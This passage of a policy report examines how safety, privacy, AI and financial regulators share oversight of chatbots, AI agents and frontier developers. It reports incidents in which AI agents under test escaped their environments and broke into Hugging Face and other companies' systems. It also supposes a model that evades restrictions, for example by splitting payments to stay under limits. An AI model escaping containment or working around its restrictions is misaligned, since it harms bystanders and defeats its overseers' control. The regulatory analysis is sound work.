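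Monitoring everyone would also produce many false alarms. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.15% of weekly users show explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users by February 2026, according to OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026), so the same share would be about 1.35 million people a week. Suppose a detector catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. Each week, it would correctly flag about 1.2 million people and wrongly flag about 9 million. If a law required human review of every flagged case and each review took five minutes, OpenAI would need about 21,000 full-time reviewers.

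A better detector would help both authorities. If it wrongly flagged only 0.1% of the other users, false alarms would fall to 0.9 million.

### Who supervises the chatbot

| | Safety authority | Privacy authority |
| --- | --- | --- |
| EU | AI Office, if one company or group made both the chatbot and its model | National data protection authorities |
| UK | Ofcom, if the chatbot falls under the Online Safety Act | Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) |
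| US | Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the states | FTC and the states |

The EU's AI Act doesn't expressly require companies to detect suicidal users, but it bans systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities, such as those due to age or disability, in ways likely to cause significant harm. Its definition of a serious incident, in Osborne Clarke's copy of the law, includes both a death and a breach of EU law on fundamental rights. A serious incident could therefore result from a chatbot failing to respond to a suicidal user or from its maker monitoring users unlawfully.

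In Britain, the Online Safety Act as passed in 2023 covers search engines, pornography sites and services on which users share content with each other. A chatbot that only exchanges messages with one user at a time may fall outside the Act. In that case, the ICO could restrict monitoring of its conversations, but Ofcom would have no mandate to require that monitoring.

Moen (2026), in *ai therapy apps and your privacy*, explains that the US health privacy law HIPAA doesn't cover most consumer apps. However, an FTC rule on breaches of health data applies to health apps. The FTC is also investigating how chatbots affect children and teenagers, according to *OpenAI rolls out age prediction for ChatGPT ahead of adult content*. It can therefore look at both privacy and safety harms, although its mandate over each is incomplete. States fill some of the gaps. ConsumerAffairs' *OpenAI adds new safeguards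 to ChatGPT amid rising mental-health concerns* reported that California was moving to make chatbots flag suicidal users and direct them to emergency help. A state law on companion chatbots took effect in January 2026.

### Finding out who is a child

A company that wants to protect children first has to find out which of its users are children. OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT* describes software that estimates whether a user is under 18 from signals such as the general topics they discuss, the times of day they use ChatGPT and the age of the account. If an eligible account appears to belong to someone under 18, ChatGPT switches on extra protections. An adult can remove them by giving a selfie or an identity document to an outside company, Persona, which deletes it within seven days and passes on only a date of birth or an estimated age. OpenAI then stops running age prediction on the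 account, so an adult can avoid continuing analysis of their behavior by agreeing to a single, more intrusive check.

OpenAI's chief executive writes in *Teen safety, freedom, and privacy* (Altman, 2025) that the company puts safety ahead of privacy and freedom for teenagers, and considers ID checks a worthwhile privacy compromise for adults. If a user under 18 has suicidal thoughts, OpenAI will try to contact the parents. If it can't reach them and harm is imminent, it will contact the authorities.

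Privacy authorities sometimes ask for more checking than safety law requires. *Age Assurance*, a joint statement that Ofcom and the ICO published in March 2026, explains how British online services can satisfy both regulators. The Online Safety Act doesn't require a service to set a minimum age, or to enforce one with the strictest kind of age check. But if a service does set a minimum age of 13, the ICO says it will generally have no lawful basis for processing younger children's data, so it should keep them out with an effective check. The ICO doesn't think profiling currently works for this purpose, probably in part because software can't profile a child's behavior until the child has started using the service. Privacy law can therefore push a company toward a face scan or a digital ID.

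In a 2026 statement, Ofcom and the ICO agree that asking users to state their age isn't enough, and that any method must be necessary and proportionate. They work through two examples, a pornography site and a large social network, and list the steps each regulator expects. For the social network, Ofcom's list includes blocking adult content until a user passes an age check, and the ICO's includes assessing the privacy risks. The regulators had already published a shared vision in 2022, and in 2024 they set out how they would work together. Biometric Update's *UK ICO and Ofcom strengthen cooperation on age assurance* reports that the topics for cooperation also included technology that identifies content and profiles users. That is closer to the problem of detecting suicidal users, but the 2026 statement deals only with age checks.

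The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *AI Chatbots’ Coming Age-Verification Headache* warns that age checks could give smaller chatbot companies a valuable new store of data, which they might be tempted to use for targeted advertising. An outside checker that promptly deletes its records reduces this danger, provided somebody verifies the deletion.

A French case shows what can happen when lawmakers leave privacy safeguards too vague. In July 2026 the French parliament banned children under 15 from social networks. On August 14 the Constitutional Council struck the ban down because it disproportionately restricted freedom of expression, according to Associated Press' *France’s top court blocks under-15 social media ban, citing constitutional freedoms* (2026). Tech Policy Press' *France’s Constitutional Council ruling tests the limits of social media bans* explains that the Council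 also objected on privacy grounds, because a ban on children forces every adult to prove their age and the law lacked adequate safeguards for those checks.

France's Constitutional Council blocked the bill banning social media for under-15s even though it required platforms to use age checks approved by the country's privacy regulator, according to Le360's *France’s under-15 social media ban blocked by Constitutional Council*. President Macron has asked for a revised version. The case concerned social networks, but a strict age limit for chatbots would also require adults to prove their age.

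### Two demands on OpenAI in Canada

In 2025 OpenAI banned a Canadian user's account for disturbing content but didn't tell the police. In February 2026 the user carried out a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. BetaKit's *OpenAI violated Canadian privacy laws, federal and provincial watchdogs say* reports that after Canada's innovation minister spoke to Altman, OpenAI agreed to strengthen its criteria for referring users to law enforcement.

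On May 6 four Canadian privacy commissioners announced their finding that OpenAI had broken federal and provincial privacy laws. Their investigation, opened in 2023, focused on early ChatGPT models, according to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Backgrounder*. They found that OpenAI had launched ChatGPT without rules for deleting data, as DWW's *Canadian privacy regulators’ joint investigation into ChatGPT released* notes. OpenAI promised improvements, including on data retention and children's privacy, and will send the commissioners quarterly progress reports.

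Within a few months, Canadian officials had pressed the same company to share more information about dangerous users and to keep less about everyone. These demands are compatible because they mostly concern different data, but they could conflict if a deletion rule applied to banned accounts. The shooting came months after the ban, so deleting everything within 30 days would have destroyed evidence that the police needed. An exception for accounts banned over violence would solve this, though the two sides would have to agree on how broad to make it.

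### Three ways to settle the conflict over chatbots

A safety authority deciding alone would have good reason to ask for monitoring of every conversation and years of storage, because it would be blamed for a missed warning but not for a data leak. A privacy authority deciding alone would have the opposite incentive. A single agency with both mandates, which the FTC partly has, could balance the two harms, but it might do so in private, as Taylor warned about single financial regulators.

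If both authorities must agree, neither can ignore the other's concerns, but decisions take longer. Under the rejected French bill, platforms would have needed the privacy regulator's approval for their age checks, so a slow regulator could have delayed the protection of children. The British regulators avoid a formal veto by agreeing on general expectations in advance, while each still enforces its own law.

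Without guidance, the company has to resolve the conflict itself. The 2026 amendments to the AI Act ban systems that produce sexual images of real people without consent, unless their makers take reasonable precautions. The European Union suggests in the preamble that these precautions could include tracking and reporting misuse "in full compliance with Union privacy and data protection law", but it doesn't say how much a company may read or how long it may keep the records. The European Commission and the EU's data protection authorities were preparing joint guidelines, planned for 2026, on how the AI Act and the GDPR apply together.

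A company in this position may delay a protection or set its own thresholds. OpenAI scheduled age prediction to launch later in the EU than elsewhere "to account for regional requirements", according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI adds age prediction to ChatGPT to strengthen teen safety*. CADE Project's *ChatGPT safety checks may trigger police action* reports that OpenAI's reviewers could tell the police about imminent threats to others, but that the company didn't automatically refer cases of self-harm, out of respect for users' privacy. That distinction may be sensible, but OpenAI chose it itself, and Tumbler Ridge showed how much can depend on where a company sets the threshold for a threat.

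### What better design can fix

One proposal is to run the detector on the user's phone, so that private messages don't have to leave it. This works well for messages between two people, but a chatbot that runs on a company's servers has to receive the messages anyway to answer them. On-device detection would do little for privacy unless the whole chatbot ran on the phone. The detector could still show a helpline number without the company learning that the user had triggered a warning.

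Automated checks without storage are more useful. The server can score each message as it arrives, discard low scores immediately and send only the most serious cases to a person. Trusted Contact also shows that an alert can be useful without a transcript.

The hardest conflict is over the cases the detector misses. Quickly deleting unflagged conversations destroys the evidence of those failures, but keeping all these conversations would severely reduce privacy. Keeping a small random sample helps measure common failures, but the sample will almost never include the conversation relevant to a particular death. Investigators would then depend on whatever copy remained in the user's account.

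### Testing for bias without collecting too much

Bias testing creates a similar problem, because nobody can tell whether a system treats a group unequally without knowing who belongs to it. The GDPR gives special protection to data on race, religion, health and several other characteristics. (Sex and age aren't on the list, so companies can test for those biases more easily.)

Suppose a city uses AI to pick out licence applications for extra checks, and 500 of its 10,000 applicants belong to a religious minority. The system flags 1,000 people, or 10%, which looks unremarkable. But they include 150 members of the minority, or 30%, and only 9% of everyone else. The city can't see this without data on religion. (The gap wouldn't prove discrimination, but it would give the city a reason to investigate.)

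The city may not need to know every applicant's religion to detect bias. A random sample of 1,000 applicants would include about 50 members of the minority, and the system would flag about 15 of them. At the rate for other applicants, it would flag only four or five, so the difference would be hard to attribute to chance. If the system flagged 15% of the minority instead of 30%, the sample would contain seven or eight flagged members, which could easily be chance. The city would then need data on all 500 members of the minority. Sampling protects privacy and still reveals large biases, but subtle biases in small groups are hard to find without collecting a lot of sensitive data.

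### The AI Act's permission

The original AI Act let only providers of high-risk systems use sensitive data to find and correct bias. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed broadening that permission. *EDPB-EDPS Joint Opinion 1/2026* (2026) comments on the proposal. It was issued by the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national data protection authorities, and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions use personal data.

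| | Who may use the data | Legal standard |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original AI Act | Providers of high-risk systems | Strictly necessary |
| Commission's proposal | Providers and deployers of all AI systems and models | Necessary for high-risk providers; necessary and proportionate for others |
| Final 2026 text | Providers and deployers of all AI systems and models | Strictly necessary for everyone |

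The EDPB and EDPS supported the wider permission in principle. They accepted that testing creates privacy risks but pointed out that undetected bias can put more people at risk. They asked legislators to restore the strict standard, limit testing outside the high-risk category to sufficiently serious cases, and give examples. The legislators restored the standard and limited the wider permission to biases likely to affect health, safety or fundamental rights or to cause unlawful discrimination. They also added the example of tools that assess applications for public permits and licences.

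The final text, Article 4a, has six conditions:

- other data, including synthetic or anonymized data, wouldn't work;
- the company limits reuse and applies strong security, such as replacing names with codes;
- only authorized people can see the data, and the company documents their access;
- no other party gets access to the data;
- the company deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first;
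- its records explain why it needed the data.

The fourth condition seems to rule out a method that works for age checks, where an outside company holds the sensitive data and passes on only the result. Authorities could decide that a contractor working for the company isn't another party, but the text doesn't specify this. The fifth condition makes it harder for a supervisor to repeat the test later. The company could keep its code and the totals for each group. Those would show the size of the gap, but not whether the company had put people in the right groups.

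The change helps most with bias that appears only after a customer starts using a system. Under the old text, a hospital that suspected software it had bought of misjudging patients from one ethnic group couldn't rely on the AI Act's permission to check, because the hospital was a deployer. It can now rely on that permission, but Article 4a expressly doesn't require it to check.

### Who decides whether a test is necessary

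The EDPB and EDPS say data protection authorities are "first and foremost" responsible for supervising the use of data under Article 4a. Market surveillance authorities decide whether a high-risk system meets the AI Act's requirements on bias.

If a data protection authority alone decided which tests a company could run, it might insist on synthetic data that hides the real pattern. A market surveillance authority deciding alone might ask for everyone's religion every year. If the two had to agree, they could approve a test in stages, with a small sample first and more data only if the result was unclear. That would work well for the city's licensing system, but the two authorities couldn't negotiate a separate plan for every AI system in use.

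Without guidance, many companies will probably avoid testing systems outside the high-risk category for discrimination. A company could be fined under privacy law if it tests and an authority later decides the data wasn't strictly necessary, while the AI Act doesn't penalize it for not testing. Discrimination law still applies, but the people affected would have trouble proving a pattern that nobody had measured. An authority might then have the mandate and the powers to stop the discrimination but lack the information it needs to act.

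### What the courts have said

Article 2(7) of the AI Act leaves the GDPR unaffected, apart from Article 4a and one other exception. This partly settles which law prevails, but not which authority's interpretation of the GDPR counts.

The closest guidance comes from a competition case. Germany's competition authority, the Bundeskartellamt, had found that Meta abused its market power by combining users' data from different services without valid consent. To do so, it had to interpret the GDPR, which is normally the job of data protection authorities. In July 2023 the EU Court of Justice ruled that the Bundeskartellamt could interpret the GDPR where its own case required this, but couldn't contradict a data protection authority's decision on the same or similar conduct. If in doubt, it had to consult the data protection authority, and could go ahead if that authority raised no objection or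 didn't reply within a reasonable time.

The EDPB and EDPS cite this ruling when they discuss cooperation under the AI Act. Its reasoning would probably apply there too, because it rests on a general duty of EU authorities to cooperate. If so, a data protection authority couldn't block a bias investigation just by not answering. But if that authority had ruled a particular test unlawful, the market surveillance authority couldn't order the company to run it. The market surveillance authority could still find that a high-risk system failed the AI Act's requirements on bias, and the company would then have to find a test that both authorities accepted or take the system off the market.

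## Advanced AI developers and agents

Taking a system off the market is a simple remedy if the system does only one job. But a general-purpose model might simultaneously answer the public's questions in a chatbot, write code for the company that developed it, and run payment software at dozens of banks.

Suppose such a model tends to work around restrictions instead of stopping at them. In the chatbot, it might give a teenager advice that its safety rules forbid. In the developer's laboratory, it might escape a closed test environment. At a bank, it might split a large payment into smaller ones to stay under a limit. A consumer protection authority, an AI regulator and a financial supervisor would each have a reason to act, and each might think it had found a different problem.

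By mid-November 2026, at least eight US states had sued OpenAI over harm that ChatGPT allegedly does to users, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026). The Florida Attorney General, for example, accuses the company of putting speed to market ahead of users' safety. California's new lawsuit is instead about what OpenAI's models did during an internal test.

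### A break-in with no customer involved

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing in a cybersecurity evaluation escaped their test environment and broke into servers at Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The Next Web reported that two models took part, including OpenAI's flagship, Sol. But OpenAI's technical report gave the "broadest confirmed role" to a research model that only OpenAI used (quoted in Andrš, 2026, *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*).

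Other developers have had similar incidents. Soares (2026) notes in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* that Anthropic reported one, and that in September Google said a Gemini model had got into three companies' systems during a test.

Hugging Face was a bystander that hadn't bought the research model or agreed to take part in the test. Most of the rules in earlier sections are written for firms that sell or use a product, so they don't fit this case well. A financial supervisor would have had no role unless the agents had broken into a financial firm. California has therefore relied on general law, while the European Commission is trying to use its powers over AI developers.

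### California's lawsuit

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on November 16. Boone reports that Bonta accuses the company of misleading the public and knowingly developing advanced models without the necessary safeguards. Bonta alleges that this is a public nuisance, a legal category for conduct that endangers the community at large. He wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits it made from them.

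*California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports that California considers the attack "entirely foreseeable" given OpenAI's poor security. Bonta counts it among "80 known incidents", according to The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026). OpenAI replies that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI lab has identified, and that it has published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards.

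Public nuisance law can apply even when there is no customer, so it fits better than SB 53, California's law on frontier developers. Under SB 53, a loss of control counts as a critical safety incident only if it kills or injures someone. A model's deception of its developer to get around controls can also count, but only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. But a court has to decide, perhaps years later, whether nuisance law applies to software testing at all.

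Bonta also had an unusual source of information in California's agreement with OpenAI, which began as a nonprofit and needed the state to clear its restructuring in 2025. Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), relaying Politico, reports that the agreement requires an internal committee to review the safety and security of each model. Bonta's office said it had been involved with the incident "since the start". California has no such agreement with most other developers, so it might hear about their incidents much later.

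Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) lists a report that the FTC demanded documents from OpenAI and Anthropic in October. A coalition of attorneys general also wants more transparency from OpenAI. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* says OpenAI "released" an experimental model, a word that could matter in court because many product laws apply only after a release.

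### Does the AI Act cover a test?

The European Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information in October, after deciding that the documents the companies had volunteered were insufficient. In *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, Constantin (2026) reports that the Commission's first requests to developers covered security, including whether models run in environments they can't escape.

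*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report that the Commission is now preparing formal investigations, which could open in December or slip to January. On the record, the Commission says only that it is assessing OpenAI's and Anthropic's replies.

The main legal obstacle is Article 2(8) of the AI Act, which excludes research, testing and development before a company puts a model on the market or into service. Bot Mutiny cites a Euronews report in which the lawyer Barry Scannell says the Act "very clearly doesn't apply" to testing. An anonymous Commission official accepts that the Commission won't police tests themselves, but argues that the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market. Hugging Face operates worldwide, and the break-in affected customers in the EU.

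The Commission's reading makes practical sense but is hard to find in the text. The exclusion depends on what stage a model has reached, not on what damage it does. Article 2(8) doesn't exempt "testing in real world conditions", but the Act defines that as testing a system outside the laboratory to gather data on how it performs its intended purpose, which sounds like a planned trial rather than an escape.

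Another argument is that a model may already be in service inside the company that made it. Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, builds it in three steps:

1. Putting a system into service includes supplying it for the provider's own use in the EU.
2. The Act also reaches providers and users outside the EU if people in the EU use the system's output.
3. A separate exemption for scientific research covers only systems whose sole purpose is research.

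On this view, a model that OpenAI's staff in Europe use for everyday coding is covered, but one still in its first tests isn't. Pistillo treats the question as open. These steps work better for AI systems than for general-purpose models, because the Act's scope mentions models only when a company places them on the market. The non-binding preamble adds that the most powerful models should always be subject to the relevant duties.

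The Commission has a stronger case when a model reaches the market. It told Soares that developers must manage systemic risks from the start of a model's main training run until its retirement. A company that sells a model may therefore have to answer for how it handled the model before the sale. OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for six months before releasing it, as Pistillo notes, so this duty could cover a lot of testing. It wouldn't apply to a research model that the company never sells.

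Even if the Commission has a mandate, some of its powers don't suit this case well. Since August it has been able to have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled, but a company can't recall a model it never sold. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher whom Soares interviewed, warns that a developer can say it has shut down the offending model and moved on to another. He suggests that regulators could restrict models' internet access until the developer fixes the problem. The Commission can also fine a company up to 3% of its yearly sales. The Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* reproduces an August regulation on how developers must give the Commission access to models it wants to evaluate.

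The Commission relies heavily on developers for information. They must report serious incidents involving the most powerful models "without undue delay", according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. OpenAI told the AI Office about the Hugging Face break-in. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, concludes that OpenAI was required to do so, but that developers may not have to report future cases. The Commission has admitted that OpenAI failed to report an earlier escape, in May, in which its models interacted with RubyGems, a software distribution service.

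| Authority | Mandate over the break-in | Main powers | Main source of information |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California's attorney general | General law, if a court agrees that it covers testing | Lawsuits and court orders | Its own investigation and the 2025 agreement |
| FTC | Consumer protection, which fits a bystander poorly | Document demands and lawsuits | Document demands |
| European Commission | Disputed for models still in testing | Fines, access to models and market restrictions | Developers' reports and information requests |
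| Financial supervisors | None unless the harm reaches a financial firm | None over the developer | Reports from affected banks |

### An agent that overpays a builder

Financial supervisors have a clear mandate once an agent moves customers' money. Suppose a customer of a British bank asks an AI agent in the bank's app to pay a builder £1,200, and the agent pays £12,000. The bank bought the agent from a software supplier, which built it on another company's general-purpose model.

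British law treats a payment as authorized only if the customer consented to it, and a bank must normally refund an unauthorized payment by the end of the next business day. The customer agreed to £1,200, so they have a good case for recovering the other £10,800. That case would be weaker if the customer had told the agent to pay all bills as they arrived, because the bank could argue that this instruction covered any amount the agent chose. Lawmakers wrote these rules for people who approve each payment themselves.

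After refunding the customer, the bank could claim the money from the supplier, which could claim it from the developer. But their contracts may cap what each owes, so the bank could bear much of the loss even if the model caused it. Which supervisors can act depends on what went wrong.

| Cause | Who could best have prevented it | Supervisor's reach |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The customer typed an extra zero | The customer, or the bank with a clear confirmation screen | The FCA can examine the screen, but the customer may bear the loss |
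| The bank let the agent make large payments without confirmation | The bank | The FCA and the PRA can both order changes |
| The supplier's code dropped a decimal point | The supplier | The FCA and the PRA normally have to act through the bank |
| A model update made the agent misread invoices | The developer | The FCA and the PRA normally have to act through the bank, which may have no contract with the developer |

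In the EU, the AI Office can reach the developer but may have no rule against misread invoices. The EU's new Product Liability Directive won't fill the gap either. It treats software as a product and applies to products that companies put on the market after December 9, 2026. But it covers injury, damage to property and loss of data, not purely financial losses. (Hugging Face couldn't use it either, because only people can claim.)

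A US examiner could not rely on federal model risk guidance, which excludes AI agents, but a bank's general duty to operate safely still applies.

Responsibility changes if the customer uses an AI assistant that the bank didn't provide. The bank sees a correctly authenticated customer making an ordinary payment, and might refuse a refund because the customer gave the assistant access to the account. However, a company that initiates payments for customers as a business may need the FCA's authorization. If the developer runs the assistant itself, the FCA could then supervise the developer directly. It's less clear how this requirement applies if the assistant clicks through the bank's website as a person would.

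### When many banks share a model

If 30 banks use the faulty agent, each bank's supervisor may see only a small loss, as with the assistants that misquoted overdraft fees.

Sharing a model also raises the chance that many banks get into trouble at once. Suppose ten banks each have a 5% chance of a serious model fault in a given year. If their models are independent, the chance that three or more have a fault in the same year is about 1.2%. If all ten rely on one model and any fault affects them all, there is a 5% chance that all ten have a fault in the same year. A supervisor that examines one bank sees a 5% risk in both cases, so it can't detect the difference without knowing which suppliers the other banks use.

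Customers also lose the chance of approval elsewhere when banks share a model. If three banks use independent models and each wrongly refuses a reliable applicant 20% of the time, the chance that all three refuse the same person is 0.8%. If they use the same model in the same way, the chance is 20%.

Real banks fall somewhere in between. They give a shared model different data and instructions, and some have staff check its output. But two suppliers' products may look independent even though both run on the same developer's model.

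Britain and the EU both have laws for suppliers that many financial firms depend on. Under Britain's critical third parties regime, whose rules took effect in January 2025, the Treasury can designate a supplier whose failure could threaten the stability of the financial system or confidence in it. The Bank of England, the PRA and the FCA can then set rules for the supplier, investigate it and give it directions. A year later, Parliament's Treasury Committee complained that the Treasury hadn't designated any suppliers.

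The EU moved sooner, and its Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied since January 2025. In November 2025, the EU's financial authorities named the first 19 critical technology suppliers, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft but not OpenAI or Anthropic. Many banks get those two developers' models through a cloud company, so DORA may give supervisors a partial view of how banks use them. *Remarks by Executive Vice-President Virkkunen on the Action plan on Cybersecurity* treats fully implementing DORA as part of the EU's response to AI-enabled attacks.

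Under DORA, supervisors can inspect a critical supplier and penalize it for withholding information, but they can only recommend that it change its product. If it refuses, national authorities can, as a last resort, make banks stop using the product. That would be drastic if the banks had no replacement ready.

Both regimes also concentrate on keeping services running and data secure. A supplier whose model stays online but misreads one invoice in 100,000 may meet every availability target while customers lose money.

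### Proposals for a frontier AI regulator

The US federal government has been improvising. The main example in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026) is the Commerce Department's use of export controls to make Anthropic disable a new model. The White House put similar pressure on OpenAI, and the government lifted both restrictions after informal negotiations. In *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, the AI policy group ARI calls the result a de facto licensing scheme and points out that no existing law requires a developer's safety practices to be adequate.

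Thomas would replace this with a body modeled on FINRA, a private organization that writes and enforces rules for US brokers while a government agency supervises it. Google has backed a version of the idea, and the Treasury secretary has reportedly helped develop another. In Thomas's version:

- every US developer with a model trained on at least 10^26 operations would have to join;
- independent board members would outnumber industry's by two or three;
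- a government supervisor would approve the rules and could write its own if the body failed to act;
- a charge on computing providers would pay for the staff, including engineers who might earn about $1 million a year.

Models that a developer uses only internally would have to pass safety tests before deployment. That requirement alone wouldn't have prevented the Hugging Face break-in, because the agents escaped during a test. But the body's staff would also audit developers' practices from training onward and could presumably check whether test environments were secure.

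The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, objects to giving one private body so much power. It notes that US securities exchanges largely governed themselves after 1934, but that Congress gave the government much more control in 1975 after gaps appeared. An AI body that could keep a product off the market would need close government supervision to satisfy the Constitution, and that supervision could bring back the delays self-regulation was meant to avoid.

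Cato would split the work among several private bodies, each supervised by an agency that already knows the subject. One might test for cybersecurity risks under the federal cybersecurity agency, and another for biological risks under the health department. Government would keep the power to impose fines and bans. This divides oversight by type of danger and, like other functional divisions, is weak where the categories overlap. A model's tendency to get around restrictions might lead to a cyberattack in one setting and an improper payment in another, and Cato doesn't make anyone clearly responsible for the tendency itself.

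ARI prefers standards that the government sets and enforces. Private firms could take over some of the checking later, with government approval. ARI also wants federal law to override state law only on narrow matters such as testing models for catastrophic risks. A developer that followed the federal rules could still face claims under other laws, so a case like California's could go ahead.

All three proposals deal mainly with severe dangers. The table compares them with relying only on regulators of particular industries.

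| Failure | One supervised private body (Thomas) | Several specialist bodies (Cato) | Government standards (ARI) | Industry regulators alone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Models break out during a test | Audits of testing practices | Cybersecurity body | Audits of safety practices | No clear authority |
| An agent overpays at one bank | Outside its main purpose | Outside the bodies Cato describes | Left to other law | The bank's supervisors |
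| The same error occurs at 30 banks | Outside unless catastrophic | Outside the bodies Cato describes | Left to other law | Each bank's supervisors, acting through the bank |

There are good reasons to leave customer harms with industry regulators. The FCA knows payment law and can make a bank refund its customers. It can also apply the same standard whether a clerk, ordinary software or an AI agent caused an overpayment. A frontier AI regulator that also had to deal with misread invoices would reasonably give them lower priority than models that could help people make bioweapons.

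Switching off the agent at one bank leaves the fault in place for insurers, hospitals and foreign banks. Only the developer can correct the model for all of them, and none of the three proposals clearly gives anyone the power to order it to do so when the harm is widespread but not catastrophic.

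## Coordination and deliberate overlap between supervisors

Lawmakers could close some of these gaps by making two authorities responsible for the same fault, so that one might catch what the other misses. In *Redundancy, Rationality, and the Problem of Duplication and Overlap*, the political scientist Martin Landau (1969) defended such duplication, which reformers usually treat as waste, as a kind of insurance. A car has two brake circuits because either may fail, and the pair is far more reliable than one alone. Landau thought government could gain reliability in the same way, and pointed out that the US Constitution duplicates a great deal through its separate branches and two levels of government. But the parts have to fail independently, because a second brake circuit is little help if one leak can empty both.

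### When a second supervisor helps

Suppose a supervisor misses 20% of serious faults in credit models. If a second supervisor is equally good and misses faults for unrelated reasons, the chance that both miss a given fault is 0.2 × 0.2, or 4%.

This assumes that both supervisors work as hard as they would alone. If each relaxes because the other is watching, and each then misses the fault 50% of the time, both miss it 25% of the time, which is worse than the 20% for one supervisor working alone. Two supervisors do better than one only if each misses the fault less than about 45% of the time, because 0.45 × 0.45 is roughly 0.20.

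Michael Ting (2003), in *A Strategic Theory of Bureaucratic Redundancy*, used a mathematical model to study when an agency that wants a job done will put in less effort because it expects another agency to do it. Agencies that share the legislature's goals are prone to this free-riding, so the legislature may do better with only one. A second agency is more useful when the agencies' goals differ from the legislature's. By this logic, two prudential supervisors might each leave a bank's loan losses to the other. A conduct supervisor would be less likely to leave unfair loan refusals to a prudential supervisor, because it knows the prudential supervisor has other priorities.

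The legal scholar William Buzbee (2003) described a related problem in *Recognizing the Regulatory Commons*. When many agencies could act on a problem but none is required to, an official gets little credit for taking it on and little blame for ignoring it, and the public doesn't know whom to press. Buzbee's examples include urban sprawl, which local, state and federal bodies can all influence. The assistants that misquoted overdraft fees at 30 banks are a similar case, since any of the banks' supervisors could look for a common cause but none has to. A law could reduce this problem by naming one authority that must respond first and leaving the others free to act if it doesn't.

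Supervisors can also lose their independence by reading the same documents, even if none of them relaxes. Suppose that in 10% of cases the bank's validation report is so misleading that nobody who relies on it could find the fault. In the other 90%, each supervisor independently misses the fault 11% of the time. Each supervisor still misses 20% of faults overall, but about 11% of faults are missed by both, nearly three times as many as if they were fully independent. Adding a third supervisor who relies on the same report would reduce the share missed by all of them only to about 10%.

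| Arrangement | Each supervisor misses the fault | Nobody finds it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One supervisor | 20% | 20% |
| Two, fully independent | 20% | 4% |
| Two, both relying on the bank's report | 20% | 11% |
| Two, each relaxing because of the other | 50% | 25% |

If the imaginary bank's report compared only total defaults with the forecast, neither supervisor would learn about group B from it, however carefully they read it. They would be more likely to find out if one analyzed individual loan records and the other studied complaints or sent in test applications.

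### When two supervisors take turns

At many state-chartered US banks, the state and federal supervisors take turns as examiner, which gives researchers an unusual chance to compare two supervisors at the same bank. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2013) used this rotation as a natural experiment. The law fixes the timing, so a troubled bank can't wait for a gentler examiner, and any consistent difference between the ratings probably comes from the supervisors.

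According to the abstract of *Inconsistent Regulators*, federal supervisors lowered banks' ratings almost twice as often as state supervisors did, and state supervisors partly offset this by raising ratings more often. According to a news report, *Sumit Agarwal*, the Federal Reserve made 76% of the downgrades at the state banks under it and the states made 24%, while at state banks under the FDIC, the FDIC made 65% and the states made 35%.

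Agarwal and colleagues noted in a 2012 draft that banks also reported more bad loans, higher capital ratios and lower profits under federal supervisors. States that were more lenient than the federal supervisors had more bank failures and more problem banks.

This gives some support to Landau, because a second supervisor acted on weaknesses that the first had tolerated. But the supervisors took turns, so a problem could go uncorrected until the tougher one returned, and the next state examination might reverse the downgrade. The 2012 draft warned that inconsistent oversight can delay corrections and impose costly changes on banks. The study doesn't compare these banks with similar banks that have a single supervisor, so it can't show whether having a second supervisor prevented failures overall. It also measures the banks' soundness but not how they treated customers.

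The Conference of State Bank Supervisors (CSBS 2012) sent the four economists comments on the draft. State regulators disputed some of the data, and one of them, Haraf, complained of bias because two of the economists worked for Federal Reserve banks. Their employment is a fair reason to read the conclusions carefully, but it doesn't explain the gap in ratings, since the economists didn't choose who examined which bank or when.

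The reasons for the gap are less certain. The 2012 draft attributed part of it to the industry's influence over state regulators and to differences in staff. The version published in 2014 found no support for the idea that state examiners were lenient because they hoped for jobs in banking, and put more emphasis on states' concern for local economic conditions. If that's right, the two supervisors disagreed partly because they had different priorities. Different priorities also keep Ting's agencies from leaving the work to each other.

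### What each coordination tool can do

In *Agency Coordination in Shared Regulatory Space* (2012), the legal scholars Jody Freeman and Jim Rossi accept overlap as a normal result of how Congress makes laws. Congress often gives several agencies parts of one problem and seldom merges them afterward, so Freeman and Rossi concentrate on helping the agencies work together. One of their successful examples is a 2010 joint rule on cars. The Environmental Protection Agency, which regulates greenhouse gases, and the agency that regulates fuel economy wrote their standards together so that carmakers could meet both with the same vehicles.

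The most common tool is a memorandum of understanding, in which agencies agree who will do what and when they will consult each other. The PRA and the FCA have one because British law requires it. A memorandum is quick to write and easy to change, and it can stop two agencies from sending a bank the same questions in the same month. However, it can't give an agency new powers, and courts generally won't enforce it.

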